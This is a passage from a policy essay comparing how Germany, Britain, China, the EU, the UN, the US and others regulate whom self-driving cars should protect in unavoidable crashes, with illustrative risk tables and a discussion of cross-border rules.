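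The commission discusses a case much like this one, in which a car on a hillside road meets several children and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. A human driver would choose whether to accept death. If a programmer makes the choice, even correctly, the driver no longer decides for themselves, and if the law dictates the program, the state becomes very paternalistic. This is close to Millar's argument for letting users choose, but the commission instead treats the case as a reason to be wary of programming such decisions at all. That doesn't help engineers, who still have to program the car to respond in some way.

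### Whether the law avoids the hardest question

One legal criticism of the act is that it does not specify whether a car should protect a larger group at the expense of a smaller one, the question that most needs an answer. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life. If a state forbids cars to save the larger group, it lets more people die than necessary. If it requires them to, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. If it does neither, it leaves the decision to companies. Each option affects someone's right to life, so on this view the legislature has to choose one and justify it.

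Vague rules are also harder to apply in software than in human driving. A human driver told to avoid harm can use common sense, but a programmer needs to know how much extra risk to one person is acceptable to reduce the risk to another. Two manufacturers could both follow the German rules and build cars that behave differently in the same crash. Neither has much reason to publicise its choice, because any choice is likely to upset some customers.

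These critics want the law to compare chances of avoiding harm. A car would then usually protect the larger group, perhaps even when someone in the smaller group was almost certain to die. They point out that surveys find strong support for saving more people, and that a law on self-driving cars needs public acceptance.

The appeal to public opinion is the weaker part of the case. The act does not forbid cars from saving the greater number of people, so it conflicts with the surveys less than the commission's rule does. And although Americans in the 2015 surveys approved of harm minimisation, they were reluctant to let the government enforce it.

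The main defence of the German position is that majorities should not decide matters of human dignity. No parliamentary majority can remove the dignity guarantee in Article 1 of the Basic Law, even by constitutional amendment. Germans adopted this protection in 1949, after the Nazi regime had treated some lives as worthless. On this view, a person on the pavement has the same right not to be used as a means whether 20% or 80% of the population wants the car to swerve, because a right that gave way to a large enough majority would not protect the people that majority was willing to harm.

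This is a strong argument against a law that orders cars to hit uninvolved people, but a much weaker one against a program that lowers everyone's risk. The commission thought such a program might be compatible with dignity. Even Hilgendorf, who chaired the working group on unavoidable harm, has suspected that the idea that one life weighs as much as any number of others will last only as long as such choices are hypothetical.

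The argument also favors a clear ban over silence in the act. If a majority of citizens may not decide that a car should sacrifice one person for three, it is hard to see why a manufacturer may. The Basic Law's fundamental rights bind the state directly but private companies mostly indirectly, and until a court rules on a real crash, nobody can be sure how far they limit a carmaker's software. This uncertainty weakens one possible defense of the act, that parliament had no need to repeat the ban because courts will read the act in the light of the constitution.

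### Evaluation and calls for change

The act required the transport ministry to evaluate it after the end of 2023 and, if necessary, again by 2030. Parliament particularly wanted to know about the act's effect on the development of autonomous driving, its compatibility with data protection, and what the authorities had learned from test permits, but it did not list the rules on unavoidable harm.

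Evidence about them could still come from vehicles in use. Operators must store data such as speed, acceleration and position whenever there is an accident, a near-accident or an unplanned swerve. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect these data and pass them to universities and other researchers, provided the data do not identify anyone. This is a step towards the systematic study of crashes that the commission wanted, but the authority also approves the vehicles, so it is not the separate investigator the commission had in mind.

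Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, raises more practical concerns in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). It argues that a compulsory test drive before operation is not always necessary, because modern vehicles can check themselves. It also asks for a workable interpretation of the duty to clear a vehicle off the road immediately after it has brought itself to a safe stop.

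## How other national frameworks handle unavoidable harm

Other countries' rules can be compared with Germany's on four points: whether they rank people by personal characteristics, whether they allow harm minimisation when this means hitting one person to save several, whether they rank a vehicle's occupants against people outside it, and who decided these matters and with what legal force. Governments outside Germany have mostly written less about the crash itself than about how a vehicle should drive beforehand.

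### Britain: a driving standard instead of a crash rule

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule for how a vehicle should distribute unavoidable harm. Parliament passed it after a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which recommend legal reforms in England and Wales and in Scotland. The act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and Britain's roads safer than they would be without them. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and must report every year on how well the vehicles in use meet the principles.

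A minister sets the standard partly because people disagree about what it should be. The Law Commissions consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles. When a previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

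The June 2026 draft has ten principles. Most describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. Principles 6 and 7 are the most relevant to who gets hurt.

Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all". They should try to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and minimise the potential for harm when risks occur. The made-up figures below show what this principle could rule out.

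| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 700 | 350 | 450 |
| Pedestrians | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 150 | 90 |
| Total | 1,200 | 800 | 840 |

Both fleets make the roads safer overall, and a regulator who only counted deaths would choose fleet A. But fleet A kills 50% more cyclists than human drivers do, so Principle 6 would presumably exclude it, even though that would mean 40 more deaths a year. The principle therefore limits harm minimisation across a whole fleet, not within a single crash.

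The strictness of the limit depends on the word "disproportionate", which the draft does not define. Suppose a third fleet saved 400 lives in total but raised cyclist deaths from 100 to 103. Some people would call that proportionate, but elsewhere in the consultation the department rejects any improvement that comes at the expense of a group's safety, which would exclude this fleet too. The draft also does not define what counts as a group. Cyclists obviously do, but it is less clear whether people over 70 do, or the drivers of small cars in Goodall's example, who take on a little extra risk whenever a self-driving vehicle moves away from a truck.

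Under Principle 7 of the draft, vehicles should interact safely with everyone, "particularly those most at risk in the event of a collision". This includes being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. Age and disability therefore affect how a vehicle should behave in ordinary driving, as they do in German traffic law. Unlike the German act, the draft does not forbid a vehicle to consider them when choosing whom to hit.

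Another version of Principle 7 in the same consultation refers to "vulnerable road users" instead of those most at risk in a collision. The difference could matter in an unavoidable crash. A motorcyclist without a helmet is more at risk than one with a helmet, so a programmer who applied the newer phrase about those most at risk would hit the rider who had taken precautions. The department probably does not intend this, since the principle is about being considerate around people, not selecting victims.

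The principles also conflict when three people are in the road and one is on the pavement. A manufacturer whose car swerves could cite the instruction to minimise harm, and one whose car brakes in its lane could cite Principle 1, on obeying traffic law. The draft does not rank the principles. It is even less useful in the tunnel case, with one occupant and one child, because Principle 6 mentions occupants and other road users together without putting either first.

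### Why Britain set no numerical target

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a safety record matching that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The department decided against this for three main reasons. Self-driving vehicles will be too few, and confined to too few places, to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to find because safety varies by type of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures only become available once vehicles are in use, but the transport secretary has to decide whether to authorise the vehicles before then.

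Some rough arithmetic supports the first reason. Suppose human drivers are involved in one death per 200 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 50 million miles a year. If the fleet were only as safe as human drivers, it would be involved in one death every four years on average, so a year without deaths would be almost no evidence that it is safer.

The problem is worst for Principle 6, the part of the draft that protects minorities on the road. If one in 20 of those deaths were a cyclist's, the fleet would be involved in a cyclist's death about once every 80 years. Regulators would need decades to learn from deaths alone whether the fleet had made cycling more dangerous, so they would have to use injuries, near misses and measurements such as passing distance.

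The department wants to test whether a vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, instead of setting a numerical standard. The test is practical and matches how participants in the department's workshops described good driving. But it does not settle whom a vehicle should protect when every option harms someone.

The draft drew on a 2025 call for evidence, which received 80 responses, 65 from organisations, according to the Department for Transport's separate summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Eleven came from safety and road-user groups, nine from insurers and seven from vehicle developers or manufacturers. No disability group replied, although Principle 7 is meant to protect disabled people, among others. A few respondents wanted more democratic scrutiny of how the government applies the principles.

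The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The next day ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK supported the draft as a foundation but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) included reducing road danger among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in London. The government does not appear to have published a final statement by early December, so it could still define "disproportionate".

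### China: minimise harm, and find someone responsible

China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for driving automation on 23 July 2025. The artificial intelligence subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee drafted them around four principles: human welfare, safety and respect for life, fairness without bias, and openness with the public.

The passage on crashes in China's guidelines comes closer to harm minimisation than anything in the German or British rules. 刘 (2025) reports in *事关驾驶自动化技术!科技部重磅发布* that in unavoidable accidents or extreme driving conditions, the system should show great respect for life and actively look for effective ways to reduce harm to people as far as possible. Li (2025) adds in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that protecting human life comes first, both inside and outside the vehicle.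 A car that ignored pedestrians to save its owner would clearly break the guidelines, but putting both groups first does not settle which one a car should protect if it can protect only one.

"Reduce harm to people as far as possible" also has two meanings. It could mean minimising total harm, so a car should swerve into one person on the pavement to save three in the road. Or it could mean protecting the people already in the car's path as far as possible, mainly by braking hard, without redirecting the danger towards anyone else. In *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025), Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, repeated the instruction without choosing between these meanings. He also said the guidelines aim to prevent the risk of algorithmic discrimination, which suggests a car should not rank people by sex or status, but neither Wang nor 刘 mentions a list of forbidden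 characteristics like Germany's.

The guidelines are more specific about responsibility, which depends on the level of automation.

| Level of automation | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| Up to level 2 (driver assistance) | The human driver |
| Levels 3 and 4 (self-driving in limited conditions) | The user or the driving system, depending on the situation |
| Level 5 (self-driving without such limits) | The driving system, unless a user steps in |

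The guidelines require that when the driving system is responsible, the authorities can trace that responsibility to a person or a company, because the system itself can't pay compensation or go to prison. Wang's English account omits this step and names developers and manufacturers directly for levels 3 and 4. The guidelines also require developers to keep clear records of their algorithms and models, available for inspection at any time. After a fatal crash, these records could be very important to a family or a court trying to find out why the car turned.

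The guidelines probably do not bind companies. The same subcommittee issued guidelines for intelligent robots on 30 November 2026, which 谷 (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, describes as a reference for researchers and research institutions. They require that robots not harm human life and that people be able to intervene and keep final control. Neither requirement would determine what a machine should do if it had half a second to act and every option would kill someone.

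A mandatory safety standard for level 3 and 4 automated driving systems takes effect in China on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its author compiled with the help of language models. The guide also describes a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, with nine articles on self-driving vehicles. Another unofficial summary, the *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, says these articles cover testing, traffic violations, insurance, crash data and recalls, but it mentions no rule for choosing between victims.

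One of the draft articles could still influence that choice by making the manufacturer or importer answer for traffic violations that a vehicle commits while driving itself, unless it could prove that the automated function was not involved. If a car mounted the pavement to hit one person instead of three, its manufacturer would have to defend both a death and a violation, but there would be no violation to defend if the car braked in its lane. Chinese law may therefore encourage manufacturers to keep cars in their lane, even though the ethics guidelines can be read as an instruction to swerve.

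### The European expert group: let the answer emerge from ordinary driving

The European Commission asked 14 independent experts for advice on the ethics of driverless vehicles. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, chaired the group, which included Nick Reed, who later worked on the Ethical Roads project. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), contains 20 non-binding recommendations, which reflect the experts' views rather than the Commission's.

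The group started from ordinary driving, although with this chair it might have proposed a ranking based on public preferences. Its first recommendation is that self-driving vehicles should put no category of road user at more risk than conventional vehicles do. This is stricter than Britain's Principle 6. Fleet B in the table above would pass, but a fleet that raised cyclist deaths from 100 to 103 would fail however many other lives it saved. The test also applies to every new model and software update, so a manufacturer could not use a safe model to make up for a dangerous one. It also could not offset extra injuries with benefits such as less congestion.

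The fifth recommendation would have vehicles correct existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each group's share of deaths and injuries with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 2% of that time and 8% of deaths, for example, they would suffer four times their share. Policymakers could then require cars to slow down near cyclists and give them more room, even if this left less room for others, but only if the cars could recognise cyclists reliably and the total harm to any other group did not rise above its present level.

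The same approach allows extra caution around young children, wheelchair users, people with impaired vision and large groups of pedestrians, because they may be harder to predict or less able to get out of the way. Like Britain's Principle 7, it takes account of some personal characteristics, but only to prevent crashes. The experts thought this went beyond the German commission, because it uses the vehicles to reduce a disadvantage that human driving helped create.

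On dilemma situations, the group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a vehicle does. It gave three reasons for not writing a fixed ranking:

- Letting a car actively choose to hit a particular person may be unethical and illegal, because it conflicts with human dignity.
- The car may be very unsure what each manoeuvre would lead to.
- There may be no clear moment at which managing risk turns into a dilemma.

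Instead, the group would accept a vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma by default if the vehicle had followed the principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. Its behaviour in the crash should "organically emerge" from how it distributes risk the rest of the time. After a crash, investigators would review the recordings and developers could update the software.

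This has an advantage over a list of victims because it makes the manufacturer answer for the speed and position that led to the crash. It also fits Krügel and Uhl's finding that people accept small shifts in risk more readily than sacrifice. But it may reintroduce a ranking of victims. Suppose that, to give cyclists more room, the software counts a cyclist's risk of death one and a half times as much as a motorist's. In a crash, it must hit either a cyclist, who would have a 50% chance of dying, or a car whose only occupant would have a 70% chance. The cyclist scores 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the motorist scores 0.70, so the software hits the motorist, even though the motorist is more likely to die.

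The group insisted that giving cyclists more room would not mean valuing their safety more than other people's. That is true of a wider gap when overtaking, which makes up for a disadvantage, but the claim is harder to defend in this crash. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by programming the extra room as a minimum distance and keeping it out of the risk calculation. The manufacturer would then need a separate rule for what the car does when it has to hit someone.

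The experts also treated traffic law as a means to safety. Where obeying a rule would be dangerous, policymakers could change the rule, have the car hand the decision to a human, or let the car break the rule if it could explain why and a court could judge the decision afterwards. This would help a car that has to cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, and it is close to what most respondents in the Ethical Roads survey wanted. But a human cannot take over in the last second before a crash, and the group wanted handovers only when there is enough time.

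The group preferred public deliberation to a fixed ranking because general principles can conflict in a particular case, and it did not think anyone could apply them mechanically from above. It recommended that manufacturers, policymakers and researchers explain the approach to dilemma situations to the public and discuss its implications with them. However, it did not say what to do if people still disagreed afterwards. A regulator who followed its advice would have a good process for reviewing crashes but might still have to choose between minimising deaths and sparing a bystander.

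### The United States: guidance that appeared and disappeared

In September 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked developers to submit a voluntary safety assessment of their vehicles, covering 15 topics, including ethics. The guidance noted that safety, mobility and legality can conflict, as when a car must cross a double yellow line to get past a vehicle blocking its lane. It also noted that the safety of one car's occupants can conflict with the safety of another's.

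The agency asked companies to resolve these conflicts consciously and intentionally, and to develop their algorithms transparently, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. A company that followed this procedural rule would at least have had to admit that it was making a choice, but the rule did not specify whether a car could rank people by age, save the larger group or put its occupants first.

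A new version of the guidance, published in September 2017 under the next administration, cut the list to 12 topics and dropped ethics, leaving it for further discussion and research. Later versions did not restore it. In 2026 the United States still has no federal rule on how automated vehicles should allocate harm, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The government remains involved in technical regulation. In November 2026, it joined China, Japan, Britain, the EU and others in proposing further work on the United Nations' technical rules for automated driving, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

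The main loss in 2017 was disclosure, because the federal government stopped asking American companies how they chose their crash rules. The companies never had to follow a particular rule.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport issued non-binding ethics guidelines for autonomous vehicles in December 2020. Under these guidelines, vehicles should protect human life before property and minimise casualties when they cannot avoid a crash. Like China's approach, they favour minimising harm but do not settle whether a car may hit an uninvolved person to save several others.

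Japan's transport ministry said in its 2018 safety guidelines that a vehicle's driving system, within the conditions it is designed for, should cause no injuries that the maker could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This standard does not apply to unavoidable crashes, but a manufacturer that blames a dilemma has to show that its car could not have avoided the crash by slowing down earlier.

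The Science Council of Japan (日本学術会議) also examined the wider ethical, legal and social problems of automated driving in its opinion *自動運転における倫理・法律・社会的課題* (2023). Three years later, IATSS, a traffic-safety society, still found it unclear how safe self-driving vehicles must be at a minimum and who is responsible when they crash. It published guidelines for level 4 vehicles, *レベル４自動運転車の安全な普及のためのガイドライン* (2026), partly to fill this gap and increase public trust.

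### What the frameworks have in common

The table compares Germany with the four frameworks that come closest to it in detail or influence.

| Framework | Personal characteristics | Hitting one to save several | Occupants and people outside | Who decided, and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: 2021 act and 2022 decree | A vehicle may not weigh people by them | Not settled | People outside may not rank lower | Parliament and transport ministry; binding |
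| Britain: 2024 act and 2026 draft principles | No ban; extra care around children, older and disabled people | Minimise harm, but no rule on numbers | No ranking | Parliament and transport secretary; the act is binding, the principles are a draft |
| China: 2025 guidelines | Avoid bias | Reduce harm as far as possible, but unclear on numbers | Protect both; no ranking | Expert subcommittee and science ministry; guidance |
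| EU expert group: 2020 report | Extra caution around people at higher risk | No fixed rule | No ranking; no group worse off than now | Independent experts; advice |
| United States: federal level | No rule | No rule | No rule | Safety agency; voluntary guidance, without ethics since 2017 |

Governments agree most about what a vehicle should do before a crash. It should anticipate danger, drive cautiously and take extra care around people who are easily hurt. Governments write much less about the crash itself, and they are vaguest about the question that divides citizens most, whether a car may turn towards someone who was safe. Supporters of harm minimisation and supporters of braking in lane can both read phrases such as "minimise the potential for harm" as backing their view.

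Hardly any of these governments has considered letting users choose crash rules. The EU experts recommended user choice for personal data, but not for crashes. The frameworks are mostly national or international, so they come closest to a mandate that sets a few limits and leaves the rest to manufacturers. Ministers and experts wrote them. Where the public took part, people answered consultations or attended workshops, but did not choose between crash rules.

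### Whether governments should stay silent

The Chinese philosopher Dashan Li argues in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms* that the purpose of moral programming is to make a car an expert driver. This requires "first-order" algorithms that let the car recognise traffic rules and drive safely, efficiently and comfortably. Li thinks "higher-order" algorithms, which apply a theory such as utilitarianism, are unnecessary and infeasible, and would make the car a worse driver. On this view, a government that regulates only how the car drives omits nothing important.

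Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, reply that the distinction is meaningless because algorithms for obeying the law or improving safety are not really moral algorithms. They think cars need moral algorithms to reduce losses in accidents, make responsibility clear and earn public trust. They therefore argue that the government should impose one setting on the whole industry, and that broad, thorough discussion can remove disagreement over what it should be.

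Li is right that most of the benefit comes from good driving, and a regulator with limited staff should spend far more time on speed and braking than on tunnels. But an expert driver who cannot avoid hitting someone still has to choose a direction, and driving skill does not determine whether a bystander's claim to be left alone outweighs two additional lives. The vehicle experts Milford and colleagues interviewed knew the technology well and still disagreed. Luo and Mei are right that somebody has to decide, but they expect too much from discussion, since some groups in the deliberation experiments never reached agreement.

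Regulatory silence is hardest to defend on sex and social status. The American and British experiments suggest that Britain could add a ban like Germany's on weighing these traits to its draft without overruling many people. Regulators have a better case for waiting to decide whether vehicles should weigh the number of people at risk, since citizens are divided over uninvolved bystanders and vehicles can seldom predict who will die. A premature mandate could also delay the switch to safer cars.

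Even then, a government could require each manufacturer to tell the public how its vehicles behave when a crash is unavoidable, including whether they may leave the lane and whether they give extra weight to their occupants' safety. Citizens would not have to agree on what the vehicles should do. Some of the means already exist. China's guidelines call for algorithm records that inspectors can check, and its Supreme People's Court told judges in September 2026 that they may order companies to hand over complete driving data after a crash. Britain considered explainability as a safety principle but left it for other parts of its regulations.

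## Regional variation and vehicles that cross borders

National rules on self-driving vehicles already differ. A country could go further and let each of its regions decide whom the vehicles should protect, or countries could agree on one shared rule. The best choice depends on where people with different views live and on what should happen when a vehicle crosses a border.

### More people under a rule they accept

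Suppose two neighbouring regions, north and south, each have a million citizens. In the north, 70% want cars to protect bystanders first and 30% want them to minimise total harm. In the south, the shares are reversed. Either rule, applied to both regions, would overrule a million people, while letting each region follow its own majority would overrule 600,000.

That gain depends on the regions having opposite majorities. The Moral Machine's country clusters mostly differ in how strong a preference is, not in which option the majority prefers. Opposite majorities are most likely where opinion is almost evenly divided, but separate rules achieve little there. If the north splits 52% to 48% one way and the south 52% to 48% the other, separate rules overrule 960,000 people, compared with a million under a single rule.

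Variation also lets regions learn from each other, and it limits the damage if one of them chooses badly. But two regions with different crash rules would need many years to find out which rule saved more lives. If there is one trolley case per 12 billion miles, as the Freewheeling blog guesses, a region whose vehicles drive 60 billion miles a year would have about five cases a year. Regions could learn much sooner whether people refuse to ride in the cars, or which passing distances lead to fewer near misses with cyclists.

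### Minorities, rights and travellers

Even in the favourable example, 600,000 people live under a rule they reject. Smaller regions would reduce that number, but only a personal setting for each person would bring it to zero. Bystanders would then bear the risk of other people's choices again.

Another objection is that basic rights should not change at a border. If a person on the pavement has a right not to be sacrificed for others, it is hard to see why that right should end at the next district. This objection is only as strong as the claim that a particular protection is a basic right. People agree much more widely on banning vehicles from ranking people by sex than on banning them from turning towards a smaller group to spare a larger one.

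PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, says governments may need to standardise the ethical choices built into driving systems, because buyers may want priority for their own safety and competition would push manufacturers to provide it. That is a good argument for a public rule, but a regional government could make one too, unless it feared that manufacturers would leave.

Travellers have a separate complaint, because they are subject to rules they had no part in making. This is already true of speed limits, but visitors can read those on a sign, while a pedestrian cannot tell which way an approaching car would turn. People who live in one region and work in another would spend much of their day under a rule they cannot vote on.

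### One car, two rules

Suppose the north and the south each adopt the rule their majority prefers, and a car drives south across the border. A truck ahead sheds its load. The car can hit the load, which gives each person inside a 40% chance of dying, or swerve onto the pavement, which gives a pedestrian a 90% chance of dying.

| People in the car | Expected deaths if it hits the load | Expected deaths if it swerves | In the north (bystanders first) | In the south (least total harm) |
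|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Hits the load | Hits the load |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Hits the load | Hits the load |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Hits the load | Swerves |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Hits the load | Swerves |

Crossing the border makes no difference to someone travelling alone. For a family of four, it cuts each member's chance of dying in this situation from 40% to almost zero and raises the pedestrian's from zero to 90%.

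The regions also have to agree on which rule a visiting car follows. If it keeps the rule of the region where it is registered, northern pedestrians will share their streets with southern cars that may swerve into them. Northerners would not get the protection they voted for, and two identical cars on the same street could behave differently. If the car follows the rule of the region where it is driving, everyone on the street gets the same treatment, but a southern family may die in the north under a rule it never voted for.

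Following local rules seems the better option. Drivers already obey local traffic law, and EU courts generally decide accident claims under the law of the country where the harm occurred. But the manufacturer would have to build, test and document both rules. The regions would also need to decide which rule applies on a road that runs along the border, with the car in the north and the pavement in the south.

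### Type approval and mutual recognition

In practice, a region or country may not be free to choose its own rules. In the EU and many countries outside it, manufacturers need type approval, which is certification that a vehicle model meets the technical rules. If an authority in one country certifies a model, other countries that have agreed to mutual recognition admit it without testing it again. For instance, a Dutch certificate is valid in Spain.

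This saves much repeated work. Sever argues that automated vehicles need a consistent certification framework and a standard set of safety tests. But a country can then no longer insist on its own harm-allocation rule without turning away certified cars. A government with no such agreement could try to keep cars out on ethical grounds, since world trade law allows some restrictions that protect public morals. *Public Morals, Trade Secrets, and the Dilemma of Regulating Automated Driving Systems* covers this area of law.

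### What the EU regulation requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets type-approval requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it has two sentences on unavoidable harm. Where there is an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also may not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it.

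The first sentence is very close to section 1e of the German act, and its odd English reads like a literal translation. The second resembles the "Mercedes rule" in the German decree but appears to go further. The German rule covers only collisions that threaten the occupants' lives, which leaves out the tunnel case, while the EU sentence has no such condition. A car programmed always to save its occupant would seem to break the EU rule there, but a car that brakes in its lane regardless of who is ahead might comply.

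The EU text adds that a vehicle's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a crash "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are. Taken literally, this could conflict with the ban on weighing personal characteristics, since a 70-year-old is more vulnerable than a 20-year-old. The regulation elsewhere gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, so "vulnerable" probably refers to the type of road user rather than to personal characteristics such as age.

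Like the German act, the regulation leaves out the ban on offsetting victims. It requires the vehicle to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, but does not specify whether the vehicle may hit one person to save three. The northern and southern rules in the example would therefore both seem to comply. The northern rule puts people outside the car above its occupants, which the text does not forbid, and the southern rule counts everyone equally. But the manufacturer, not the region, chooses between them when it designs the car.

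Within about a year, limits that the German parliament and transport ministry had written for Germany became EU law in nearly the same words. The Commission adopted them after an opinion from a technical committee on motor vehicles. Citizens of other member states who object to the limits can make the same complaint as travellers, that they are subject to rules written for another country, even when they stay at home.

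Under the regulation, vehicles must follow the traffic rules of the country where they operate, and member states can still regulate how and where the vehicles circulate. The 2022 text covers only vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a predefined route, or that park themselves. A private car that drives itself from Munich to Milan falls outside it, but a driverless truck on a fixed route between depots in two countries could qualify. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026.

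These rules can differ within a single country. A UK government memorandum explains what the 2022 regulation means for Northern Ireland, where EU type-approval rules still apply after Brexit. Great Britain's draft principles contain no ban on weighing personal characteristics, so a car taken by ferry from Belfast to Liverpool leaves the area where the ban applies.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for common rules on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists preventing "fragmented national approaches" among the benefits. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted on the same rules twice, once for each of two treaties. The 1958 treaty, which has 62 parties, provides for mutual recognition,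 but the 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not.

The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty on 30 July 2026, which gives them until the end of January 2027 to object. Blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of 62). Otherwise it takes effect on the day of its adoption, which fits Britain's expectation of early 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date, is not initially bound by it.

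Under the 1998 treaty, countries have more freedom. Each is expected to start adopting all or part of the rules into its own law, and must explain in writing if it finds it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told UN colleagues that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

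The UN text offers little guidance on harm allocation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the January draft, quotes a requirement that the system not cause a collision and, if one is unavoidable, aim to reduce its severity. This requirement has neither of the EU's two limits. It would not stop a car from giving priority to the young, and "severity" could mean the total number of deaths or the injuries of whoever is already in the car's path.

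Mutual recognition makes this vagueness matter more. The session reports describe rules that rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use and a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. One country's authority judges that argument, and the others accept the result. If the safety case includes a rule for unavoidable crashes, a few officials in one country may approve that rule for dozens of countries.

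Those officials may also apply different standards. The UN regulation requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport reports that the Dutch authority is considering whether to compare automated lane-keeping systems with people who qualify to train as driving examiners. Britain prefers to describe a competent and careful driver by a list of behaviours. In May 2026, it proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard "accounting for national specificities" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Manufacturers will have a reason to seek approval wherever the interpretation suits them best. Britain has some protection against this, because a vehicle with type approval will still need separate authorisation to drive itself on British roads.

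### Federal vehicles on state roads

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles. A state may not set its own standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal safety standard already covers, unless the two are identical. States license drivers, write traffic laws, set insurance requirements and decide whether driverless vehicles may operate on their roads.

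No federal standard covers harm-allocation rules, which may leave states free to write their own, even though these rules are part of a vehicle's design and so would seem to be a federal matter. State courts could also create differences. If one jury holds a manufacturer liable because its car swerved and another because its car stayed in lane, the manufacturer faces conflicting rules even if no legislature has acted.

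The federal government is moving towards more uniform rules. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, an area traditionally left more to the states. Guthrie's *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* (2026) reports that a bill, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, is meant to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across all states. Such a law would probably prevent a state from setting its own harm-allocation rule for vehicles, but not its own speed limits.

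The bill's supporters include the American Trucking Associations, whose members have an interest in it because a truck may cross several states in a day. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment. But not all state officials want separate rules. AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle administrators, called the international harmonisation of safety standards a critical opportunity for innovation and public safety.

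A state can restrict where driverless cars operate without regulating their design, as California did on 11 November 2026. Its Department of Motor Vehicles amended the permit of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to bar driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and that a widely shared clip showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. The department called this an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo's cars could still use surface streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

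The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A defender of regional variation could point out that one state found a problem and riders in three others benefited within days. A critic could reply that a Californian agency had in effect set the rules for people in Arizona, Florida and Texas, who have no say in how the agency works. Both points are right. A state's crash rule could spread in the same way if a manufacturer preferred to write one program for the whole country.

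### Differences that belong to the place

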